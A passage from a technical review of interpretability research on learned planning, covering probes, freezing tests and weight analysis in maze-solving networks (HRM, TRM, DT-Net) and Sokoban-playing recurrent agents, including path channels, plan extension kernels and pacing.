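HRM's share of valid paths rises from 24.7% after the first segment (step 0) to 88.7% after the second, and then to about 93%. Over the whole run, the path-membership probe's accuracy on the high-level state rises by only 0.6 points, from 98.2% at step 0. An error rate of 1.8% means about 16 wrong cells per maze, enough to break most routes, so accuracy per cell can be high even when the share of complete paths is low.

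The loss scores the complete path after the first segment, so training favours an early answer, but it can't guarantee that the network has enough computation to find one. Each segment applies 24 transformer layers, so the network has applied 48 by the end of the second. A signal that followed the corridors one cell per layer would by then have covered less than half of a 110-step path. HRM must move information faster, which its attention layers allow by connecting distant cells directly. The output format alone doesn't account for this finding, which rules out a search that advances one cell per layer but not faster versions of the same search.

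HRM's developers described a longer process. From a series of images, they concluded that the network seems to "explore several potential paths simultaneously", then eliminate blocked or inefficient ones, sketch a solution and refine it. They called this reading preliminary. Their images include moments within a segment, so the early stages could happen before Rodrigues and Kang's first measurement.

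The images are also hard to interpret because part of the route they show may come from the decoder. The HRM team made each image by running an additional high-level update on the current states and then applying the head. The decoder was therefore a four-layer transformer that can combine information from all 900 cells.

HRM's decoded map can also show several routes when the network isn't comparing them. In the loop-free mazes used for DT-Net, a second route is always an error, but in Maze-Hard it may be just as short as the first. If the network hasn't yet applied the tie-breaking rule, its best prediction gives cells on both routes a substantial probability. Both routes can then appear in the image without the network ever having represented either one as a separate candidate. Images from mazes with a single shortest path would help distinguish uncertainty about ties from a search among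 alternatives.

After this early change, HRM's state moves little. Rodrigues and Kang found an average cosine of 0.995 between the high-level states of consecutive segments, and a single direction accounted for 70.6% of the variation across 300 mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* likewise finds simpler trajectories for mazes than for Sudoku. But in rare cases a maze run is drawn to what the study calls a spurious attractor, a stable state that encodes a wrong answer.

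### How far a change spreads in HRM and TRM

The names "high-level" and "low-level" suggest that one module plans the whole route while the other works out local details. Miyanishi and Morimura, in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested this by adding random noise to the hidden vector of one cell and measuring which other vectors changed. For a disturbed cell v, they calculated

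$$L(v) = \frac{\text{change in cells at most one step from } v \text{ along the path}}{\text{change in all cells}}$$

A value of 0.4 would mean that 40% of the total change stayed in the immediate neighbourhood. If changes were spread at random, the value would be 0.026.

In HRM, disturbances within the high-level state scored 0.373 on average over 50 mazes. In TRM they scored 0.580, compared with 0.032 for TRM's low-level state. A high-level update thus acts mostly near the disturbed cell, although the name "high-level" suggests a broader effect. When HRM carries the disturbed state into later cycles, the effect spreads more widely. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that many local updates add up to the complete solution.

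The output format may account for part of this pattern. The head reads each cell's label from that cell's own high-level vector, so the label has to stay at that cell. The neighbourhood in the formula includes the disturbed cell itself, so a vector that merely kept its own disturbance would raise the score. TRM makes this explanation more plausible because it updates both of its states with the same network and weights. The updates differ in their inputs and in whether the head reads the result, and the head reads the local state.

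The output format doesn't determine how far information travels between cells, so the experiment shows something new about HRM, which is that its high-level state is not a global planner. The experiment doesn't identify the algorithm, since both searching and removing dead ends could work through local updates.

### Freezing pixels in DT-Net

In their freezing test on DT-Net, Zhou and colleagues held each pixel's hidden vector fixed once its label had stopped changing. They used an unmodified run of 120 iterations to find the time of the last change, which they call the arrival of the answer. In 9×9 mazes, the answer arrived after 6.2 iterations on average.

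The full results also cover a one-iteration delay and larger mazes. On 33×33 mazes, which are much larger than the ones DT-Net was trained on, the unmodified network solves only 19 of 32 by iteration 120.

| What the researchers held fixed | 9×9 mazes solved | 33×33 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 19 |
| Each label, stored outside the network | 32 | 19 |
| Each vector, at the answer's arrival | 0 | 0 |
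| Each vector, one iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Each vector, two iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Each vector, four iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| All vectors, at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

The second row shows that the labels were already correct when Zhou and colleagues froze the vectors, so the failures come from how the frozen vectors affect the rest of the computation, except for a small part that could come from the head. The head also reads neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's label can still change. This happened to 2.9% of the pixels frozen on arrival in 9×9 mazes and to 0.3% of those frozen four iterations later.

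The start of such a failure is easier to trace in the looped transformers, because each position depends only on earlier ones. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer was readable, positions 1 and 2 stayed correct and position 3 was the first to fail. By then position 1 had missed only one update. In networks trained only on the last position, that missed update lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors grew after that.

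In DT-Net, the definition of arrival may exaggerate the result. The network may label a corridor pixel in a side branch "off the path" from the start, because most pixels are. That label never changes, so the pixel's answer presumably counts as having arrived at once, before the network has computed anything there. If DT-Net fills dead ends, this pixel still has to pass a signal from the end of the branch to the junction, and freezing it blocks the signal. Separate results for pixels whose labels changed during the run would show how much these default labels contribute.

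Either way, the result goes beyond the output format's guarantee, which covers only whether the head can read each pixel's label.

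## Probes and interventions in an agent that outputs moves

Unlike a network that outputs a whole path, the Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues doesn't need the route in its final hidden state, only its next move. If a probe decodes a longer route from this agent, the output format can't explain it. Bush and colleagues proposed that the agent plans, and tested this by probing for its future movements, watching the decoded routes form, and changing those routes to see whether its behaviour changed too. They describe the result as the first mechanistic evidence that a model-free agent, one without an explicit model of its environment, can learn to plan.

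Their agent is a DRC(3,3), which has three layers that each run three times, or for three ticks, per move. They trained it on 250 million moves in 8×8 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. After training, it always makes the move it gives the highest probability, so its play is deterministic.

### Two properties of each square

Bush and colleagues chose two properties that a planning agent might represent for each square of the board:

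- **Agent direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each property has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent will next enter a square from the left, the square's agent direction is "left". If it won't step there again before the episode ends, the label is "never". The labels change during the game, because after each visit a square's label refers to the next one.

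The probes' labels come from the agent's own later behaviour rather than from a solver. If the agent takes a detour or fails the level, the label is still the route it took. The probes therefore measure how well the hidden state predicts what this agent will do, which can differ from the best solution. The probes for HRM instead had the dataset's path as their target.

The labels record only the route the agent finally took. If the hidden state encodes a route that the agent later abandons, a probe that decodes that route correctly still gets a low score.

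### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 boards) and tested them on 1,000 others (about 26,000 boards). They trained separate probes for each layer, using the hidden state after the last of the three ticks, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The one-square probes receive 32 numbers and have 160 parameters. The larger probes receive a 3×3 patch and have 1,440 parameters. Baseline probes of both sizes receive the raw board.

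The published scores imply that "never" is the correct label for about 80% of squares for agent direction and about 90% for box direction. A probe that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 80% or 90%, which is why Bush and colleagues report macro F1 scores. The F1 score for each label combines its precision P (the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct) and its recall R (the share of squares with that label that it finds):

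$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 80% of squares are labeled "never", a probe that always answers "never" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for that label. Its F1 is 0.89 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1, the average over the five labels, is only 0.18. The table shows the probes' macro F1 scores, averaged from the published scores for each label.

| Probe input | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 patch | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 patch |
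|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baselines are barely better than always answering "never". The only direction they ever predict is "right", and those predictions are correct 27% of the time for both properties. Presumably they answer "right" wherever there is a box, since the agent can enter a box's square only by pushing the box off it.

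Widening the probes' input from one square to nine roughly doubles the baseline scores but adds at most 0.08 to the scores on the hidden state. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with 5×5 and 7×7 patches, and conclude that the agent stores information about each square's future at that square's own position in the hidden state. The DRC doesn't need to store it there to output moves, because its output head reads the whole grid and could use a route stored elsewhere.

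The scores imply about three wrong agent directions per 64-square board in layer 3, and fewer than one wrong box direction in layer 2. A single error can break a route, and many of the decoded boards Bush and colleagues show contain errors. They found more errors in the agent's path than in the box routes, mostly where the agent walks without pushing a box.

They also tested other ways the agent might represent its future. Probes that predicted only whether the agent would enter a square scored only slightly higher than probes that also predicted the direction, so the hidden state contains the directions too. Probes for the agent's action one to ten moves ahead beat a baseline on the raw board only by a small margin, even though they received a layer's entire hidden state and had 10,240 parameters. The agent therefore doesn't seem to store a linearly readable list such as "left, left, up,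 right". The small probes decode something closer to a map with arrows. When the map contains several box routes, it doesn't show which one the agent will follow first.

### How the routes form and change

Bush and colleagues next applied the one-square probes after successive ticks or moves, mainly in levels they had designed to make the box routes easy to see. In some examples a route grows from a box towards a target, in others it grows from a target back towards a box, and the two parts can meet in the middle. Several routes can also grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which extends paths from both ends at once. The 2026 study *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* turns the findings into a checklist and cautiously describes the growth as "consistent with bidirectional search".

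Some decoded routes change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the first route takes a box down a short corridor to a target. This can't work because the box would block the corridor and stop the agent from getting behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces the short one. In another level, the decoded routes first take two boxes to the same target. One box can't reach any other target, and the other box's route then changes to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as the agent evaluating its plans. They show five examples of routes that turn out to be infeasible and five of boxes routed to the same target.

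They also changed the levels in ways that the agent had not met in training:

- **A new wall.** When they blocked a decoded route after the first move, a different route appeared over the following moves in all five examples.
- **A missing wall.** When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the decoded route switched to it in three of five examples and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the agent may mark some routes as finished and stop working on them.
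- **More boxes.** Routes still connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six of each, although all training levels had four.
- **No agent on the board.** Box routes formed even in levels where the agent had no position and could not affect anything. In some of these levels they later disappeared, which Bush and colleagues could not explain.

These examples make it unlikely that the agent merely recalls routes from similar training levels. But Bush and colleagues selected them for illustration and did not count how often each pattern occurs in ordinary levels.

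Their measurements of thinking time cover many more levels. They made the agent stand still for the first five time steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 score rose over these ticks in all three layers, so the decoded routes came closer to what the agent later did.

In a related test, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor for good. The agent needed more thinking time for longer corridors:

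| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four additional squares took one more time step, or three ticks. This fits a route that grows by a little more than one square per tick. In five examples with corridors of length 14, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent's next planned move changed from pushing the box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

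Thinking time helps to distinguish planning from memorised responses, which should not improve while the agent waits. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's blog post about the study, makes this argument. However, other step-by-step procedures also produce better results with more time. DT-Net's path maps improve in this way, though DT-Net probably fills in dead ends without ever comparing plans.

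Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. They trained new probes for each copy, since each behaves differently and needs its own labels. Most of the improvement in the probes came early. Copies with higher probe scores also tended to gain more from five thinking steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. This correlation is limited evidence for planning, because many abilities improve during the same period of training. The interventions test the connection more directly.

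### Changing the route

For the main interventions, Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent normally takes a short route but could also take a longer one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by two routes. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, it can push one box to its target by two routes. They made 25 levels of each type and produced 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

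In an Agent-Shortcut level, the intervention works as follows:

1. At every time step, add the agent-direction probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state at each square of the short path.
2. At the first square of the long path, add the weights for the direction from which the agent would enter it. Stop once the agent has stepped there.
3. Let the agent play on, and count a success only if it solves the level by the long path.

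Box-Shortcut interventions do the same with the box-direction probe and add the direction weights at the box's starting square. The control uses the weights of untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the standard deviation over five probes.

| Layer changed | Agent path, trained probe | Agent path, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
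| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

Trained probes did better in every case, but random probes sometimes succeeded too. Five results averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one random probe must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. This may be because any large disturbance along the short path makes the agent avoid it. The result is therefore clearest for box routes in layer 3, where random probes almost never succeeded. A stricter control would use the trained weights for a wrong direction, which would show whether the content of the change matters as well as its location.

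Leaving the "never" weights out of the intervention reduced the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and that it builds box routes differently. Small changes to the hidden state had little effect, and very large ones lowered the success rate, probably because they pushed the state far from anything that occurs in normal play.

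The decoded routes changed along with the behaviour. In the examples shown, the arrows follow the long route four moves after the intervention began. An arrow at an edited square means little, since adding a probe's weights for a label directly raises the probe's score for that label. But the researchers edited only the first square of the long route, so the arrows along the rest of it must come from the agent's own computation.

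In HRM, by contrast, removing the directions that probes read had almost no effect, as Rodrigues and Kang found.

Bush and colleagues also used interventions to improve the agent's play. They built 200 "Cutoff" levels with a corridor that the agent blocks by pushing a box onto the target at its entrance. Without thinking time it solves none of them. Two kinds of change, made separately or together, let it solve levels that it would otherwise fail:

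- The agent-only change adds the direction from which the agent would enter the corridor, at the entrance.
- The box-only change adds a direction at the box's square that would move the box out of the way.

In layer 2, the agent-only change was very successful, while the box-only change did no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box-only change was more successful than the agent-only change. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its planned movements in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. These results are harder to attribute to general disturbance than those from the shortcut levels, because the agent has to solve a level it normally fails.

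### Other networks, Mini PacMan and mazes

The DRC's grid-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit it to Sokoban, so Bush and colleagues repeated parts of the study on other networks. After 100 million moves of training each, a DRC with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of new levels, and one with nine layers and a single tick solved 94.2%. Small probes decoded both properties from each network, and interventions changed the behaviour of both networks.

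In the nine-layer network, probes for box direction were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but interventions to change a box's route worked much better in layer 6. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't identify the layer where an intervention will have the most effect.

The most informative comparison is with a ResNet, which has no recurrence and so carries nothing over from one move to the next. It has 24 blocks of layers and processes the board once per move. Probes for box direction improved until about block 10 and probes for agent direction until about block 16, and then both got worse. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then how to move the agent. Interventions worked in both kinds of shortcut level after the researchers made the changes four times as large. They were very successful in the first block, although the probes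 were more accurate in later blocks.

The ResNet's decoded routes can't be due to pre-caching, in which a network computes something now for use in later steps. The ResNet has no memory, so it can't pass a route to a later step, and training can only have favoured computing one for the current move or for the estimate of future reward. Memory may still be one reason why the DRC stores routes, but an agent without memory can develop them too. Bush and colleagues call the evidence for planning in the ResNet preliminary. They show box routes block by block for four levels, and in two of these the network had a successful plan by block 10.

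They also trained a DRC(3,3) to play Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. The original agent-direction probe detected little in this network. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would enter within the next 16 moves. One square of hidden state was enough to predict whether the agent would enter a square, but predicting the direction worked much better with a 3×3 patch.

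The decoded paths often led to a power pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and Bush and colleagues describe this as planning ahead over a varying distance. The evidence is weaker than for Sokoban because the researchers chose the 16-move limit after their first attempt had failed, the scores were lower, and they report no interventions. They suspect that their labels only correlate with what the agent represents.

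The blog post adds an experiment that is closer to the path-output networks. Its author trained a DRC to walk through mazes between 5×5 and 25×25 squares, and a probe to predict which squares the DRC would enter. The layers before the output head are convolutional, so they can process a maze of any size, but the output head expects a fixed number of inputs. The author therefore left out the head and ran the remaining layers on larger mazes. With enough ticks, routes could be decoded in mazes of up to 199×199 squares.

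In these large mazes, a route forms even though the network can't output anything. Its training task also didn't require a path map, unlike DT-Net's. However, the results are preliminary and consist of images, without scores, baselines or interventions. The marked squares also don't show how the network found them. The agent could be filling in dead ends, which would make the full route decodable without the network ever comparing alternatives.

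### Testing the rival explanations

The Sokoban experiments give different answers to the rival explanations for a decoded route.

The study all but rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the agent, finds the route. The one-square probes can't trace a route across the board, and because they apply the same weights at every square, they can't simply memorise which positions are often on the route. Bush and colleagues didn't train probes on an untrained network, which would spread some information about the board to neighbouring squares even without training. Their probes on early copies of the agent are only a partial substitute for that test. But even a probe on a raw 3×3 patch scored only about half as high as one on the trained hidden state. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reads a Sokoban agent's routes directly from its channels, without any probe.

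**The current board may determine the agent's future moves.** The probes are too small to simulate the game, but they could still learn the agent's habits. The corridor levels are good evidence against this explanation. The agent starts from the same board with or without thinking time but then makes different moves, and in the examples the decoded path changes accordingly. A baseline that sees only the board can't predict this difference. However, Bush and colleagues show it for only five levels and report no test with equally good routes, so the study weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

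The "never" class has an F1 score of 0.98 for agent direction and 0.99 for box direction, so the hidden state distinguishes squares on the agent's future route from squares off it. This rules out a simple field of local directions that happen to join up, because such a field would produce arrows almost everywhere.

Training on future squares can't directly explain why the agent represents a route, because no training target specifies those squares. Working out a route could still help the agent estimate its future reward. Bush and colleagues did not train an agent without that estimate, so its contribution to the route representation is unknown. Estimating reward can't be the route's only use, because changing the represented route also changes the agent's moves.

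The interventions show that the decoded route affects the agent's moves, at least in the agents Bush and colleagues tested and the levels they designed. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and also found that its plan representation has a causal effect and improves with more computation, so the finding does not depend on a single trained network. It remains unclear how much of the effect in Agent-Shortcut levels comes from the meaning of the added weights and how much from disturbing the short path.

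### Does this count as planning?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually say that an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of its environment to predict the results of possible actions and then picks the best one. AlphaZero, which searches through future moves in board games, is an example. By that definition a DRC can't plan, because it has no such model. Bush and colleagues therefore require only that an agent forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by using any method to predict their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

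The probes and the decoded routes support the first condition, and the interventions support the third. The second has the least support. Bush and colleagues argue that the box routes are predictions of consequences, since they describe how the agent's actions will move the boxes. But an agent can predict what a plan will do without judging whether the plan is good. Their evidence for judgement is mainly routes that change after running into a problem.

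A simpler mechanism could produce the same changes. Each target might hold only one incoming route, so that when two routes reach the same target, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one, which then spreads elsewhere. The network would appear to revise its plan, although it never compared the results of two plans. The decoded routes alone can't distinguish this mechanism from a comparison of plans, so it is unclear whether the agent meets the second condition. A direct test would be to find something in the hidden state that tracks how good a route is, change it, and check whether the agent switches routes.

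Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a definition of planning for language models that does not require comparing plans. They require an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They argue that predicting future outputs from a hidden state is not enough, because a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model isn't planning.

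A language model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If it plans, its representation of "accountant" should make it write "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features like this in the Qwen-3 models. When they set these features to zero where the models had correctly chosen "an", performance got worse. When they made the features five times as strong where the models had failed, the models chose "an" much more often. Longer-range planning was rare, even when the large models completed rhyming couplets.

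The agent-only change in the Cutoff levels comes close to meeting this definition. It adds a later step, entering the corridor, to the hidden state. To take that step, the agent must first push the box aside, a move the researchers did not specify. So when the intervention succeeds, the representation of the later step has changed an earlier move that makes it possible. The entrance is only a few moves from the agent, though, so this demonstrates planning over a short distance. The shortcut interventions influence much longer routes, but in those the researchers also block the alternative at every time step.

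## Reading the weights of an agent that outputs moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes to find routes in their Sokoban agent. Training a probe always raises the question of how much of the result is due to the probe, which *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the attribution problem. Weight analysis avoids this problem because it uses no trained decoder that could have produced the route itself. Researchers look for individual numbers in the hidden state that track the route, then trace which weights produce those numbers and which weights turn them into a move. The weights are also the same for every level, whereas an intervention directly tests only the levels that researchers try it on.

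A team at FAR AI studied a DRC agent's behaviour and probed its hidden state before reading its weights.

### The agent and its plan

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for two billion moves, eight times as many as Bush and colleagues used. It solves 99.3% of the easiest test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. Linear probes again decoded its future movements, this time in the hard levels. The probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

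To test whether the agent uses this plan, the researchers edited the hidden state at about 24,000 moments in hard levels, each time raising the probe's score for a different direction. The agent's next action changed to match the edit in 49.3% of cases for box directions and 7.1% for agent directions. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, and there were many of these. When a moment counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the hidden state may still have contradicted the edit.

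The plan also forms on boards larger than any in training. The output head can't process them, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes for the next move. The probes matched the original head on 77.9% of moves in medium levels. With the probes, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels that fitted within 10×10. It also solved simple zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, regardless of thinking time. Later analysis of the weights suggested a reason for this failure.

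### Pacing

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. Every step costs it 0.1 points in this version of the game, so training should remove the habit unless it brings some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and argue that the benefit is extra computation. They found 13,702 such cycles in medium levels and tested the idea in several ways:

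- **Timing.** Most cycles start within the first five steps, when a hasty push can make the level unsolvable.
- **Thinking time.** Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- **Substitution.** When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.
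- **Quality of the plan.** At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes without a cycle. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them.
- **Retraining.** They trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same.

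The retraining result is the hardest to explain another way, because retraining changed the incentive and produced the predicted behaviour. Some cycles are probably accidents, though. The agent also doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing, since a probe for this reached an F1 of only 31%.

Pacing helps only because the route in the hidden state can improve while the agent paces, so a network without memory can't benefit from it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters for comparison, and a probe predicted its box moves about as well as the DRC's, with roughly 80% accuracy 50 steps ahead. But the ResNet's plan doesn't improve over successive moves. Of their main findings, only the plan representation held for the ResNet, and their scores for it measure prediction, not the effect of interventions. A smaller recurrent agent, with one layer and one tick per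 move, also paced and improved its plan with time, but it didn't plan as far ahead.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the same DRC(3,3) in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which they presented at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

Taking the same one of a layer's 32 numbers at every square gives a map of the board, called a channel, and the three layers have 96 of them. The researchers inspected all 96 and sorted them by what high activity at a square seems to mean. (In some channels the sign is reversed.)

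| Group | Channels | Meaning of activity at a square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly the location of a target, sometimes of a box or the agent |
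| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box-right channel is active on three adjacent squares in a row, the plan is to push a box right three times. The probes had decoded this same map of arrows, but here each arrow is a single number that the network itself computes.

Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network represent two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions, which a simple map of arrows would have trouble doing. A long-term channel holds the later push while the earlier one occupies a short-term channel and blocks the transfer. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

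The researchers labelled the maps by looking at them, guessing what each one meant and comparing the guess with the agent's later moves, so the labels did not come from the weights alone. Many maps are a square or two off the true position, so the team chose the best-fitting of 25 possible shifts for each channel. This leaves some freedom to fit the data, but much less than the 160 weights of even the smallest probe. As a check, they predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels the correlation averaged 66%, compared with 21% from the board alone, so these channels do more than copy the input.

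### How the weights extend a route

Channels influence each other through kernels, small blocks of weights, usually 3×3, that carry activity from a square to its neighbours. The kernels that read the board image start the plan. In a box-right channel, for example, they activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, so the route begins at both ends.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces one square at a time. One set works forward from the boxes and another works backward from the targets. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is just to the right of square 3. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2 and 3, so the box-right channel should become active on all three. In a simplified version with invented weights, each square's activity v becomes

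$$v_s \leftarrow 0.5\,v_{s-1} + 0.5\,v_{s+1}$$

The term for the left neighbour is the forward kernel, and the term for the right neighbour is the backward kernel. The box keeps the value of square 1 at 1.

| Situation | Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the box starts a route | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The target also keeps square 3 at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
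| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The route has reached square 2, but square 3 is a wall | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

When both ends are active, the pieces meet after one update and reinforce each other. The real network also needs a signal to stop the extension, because otherwise the kernels would carry activity past the target. Other channels and the kernels that read the board supply negative values at targets, at walls and next to boxes.

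Other kernels handle corners by passing activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network tends to extend a route straight and turn only when that fails.

Together, these weights encode the effect of a push, such as a box moving one square right when it is pushed right. Taufeeque and colleagues call them a transition model, the part of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded routes that the routes grow from both ends, and the kernels show how this happens.

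### Pruning and choosing

The last case in the table shows how the network abandons a blocked route. A wall produces a negative value, and the same kernels that extend a route spread this value back along the blocked one.

In a 20×20 level that the researchers built, a route grew backward from the target to a junction, continued straight, turned and ran into a wall. Negative activity then spread back towards the junction and weakened that branch. Another branch replaced it and connected with a route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall.

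They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels because they also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions.

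That competition decides between two open routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, while each reinforces itself. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5 at the box's square, and each update doubles a value and subtracts the other direction's old value. The values become 0.7 and 0.4 after one update and 1.0 and 0.1 after two, so the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.9. In a level with two equally good routes, the real network settled on one within a few moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

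### From the route to the next move

The network still has to convert box routes into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, and one kernel copies the box-down map into an agent-down map shifted up by one square. Four next-action channels then pick out the direction at the agent's current position, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the output head reads it.

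Taufeeque and colleagues tested this chain by editing channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent choose a different move. The 2024 probes provide a comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that the output head reads | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's position | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
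| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Hidden state, with the box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Hidden state, with the agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The output format explains the top row, but not why editing the box-movement channels works so well. Agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The test also included moments when the agent was pushing one, which lowered the score for those channels.

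These edits change the next move, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent needs the distant parts of its route. A separate experiment tested the stored plan by erasing the memory of some channels. At every step, the researchers replaced the values in these channels with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty hidden state. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

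The agent therefore depends on route information carried over from earlier moves. The output doesn't require this information, yet identifiable weights build the arrows, store them and turn them into moves. This is more than the probes could establish, and it makes it very hard to argue that the route is an idle by-product.

The mechanism also explains why the real network's plan fades on boards much larger than those it trained on. In the simplified example, activity fell in a similar way, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, as the route moved away from the box. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. The same change would raise the value at square 3 in the simplified example from 0.25 to 0.36. A larger factor of 1.4 made the plan for one 40×40 level get stuck in a loop. Repairing a failure by changing chosen weights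 is good evidence for the account, although the researchers tried the repair on only a few types of level.

### Does the network compare routes?

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans, and this requirement had the least support. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans. They had looked for such values with a probe and found none.

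The researchers who read the weights argue that the activity of the path channels itself serves as a value. This activity falls when a route hits an obstacle, and the network picks the route with the stronger activity. The slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

One experiment shows that this value reflects which route connects first or most strongly. The researchers built a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both routes almost finished. With two squares left on each, the network chose the longer route, whose final squares lay in a straight line and so gained more activity. With three squares left on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network doesn't compare lengths, but short routes usually win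 because they take fewer updates to complete.

The network evaluates routes only in a limited way. It detects that a route is blocked and rejects it for that reason, not just because another signal happens to be stronger. But it doesn't calculate the total reward of two complete plans and choose the one with the higher total. It also handles each box separately instead of representing whole future boards, and conflicts between boxes can make it fail. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

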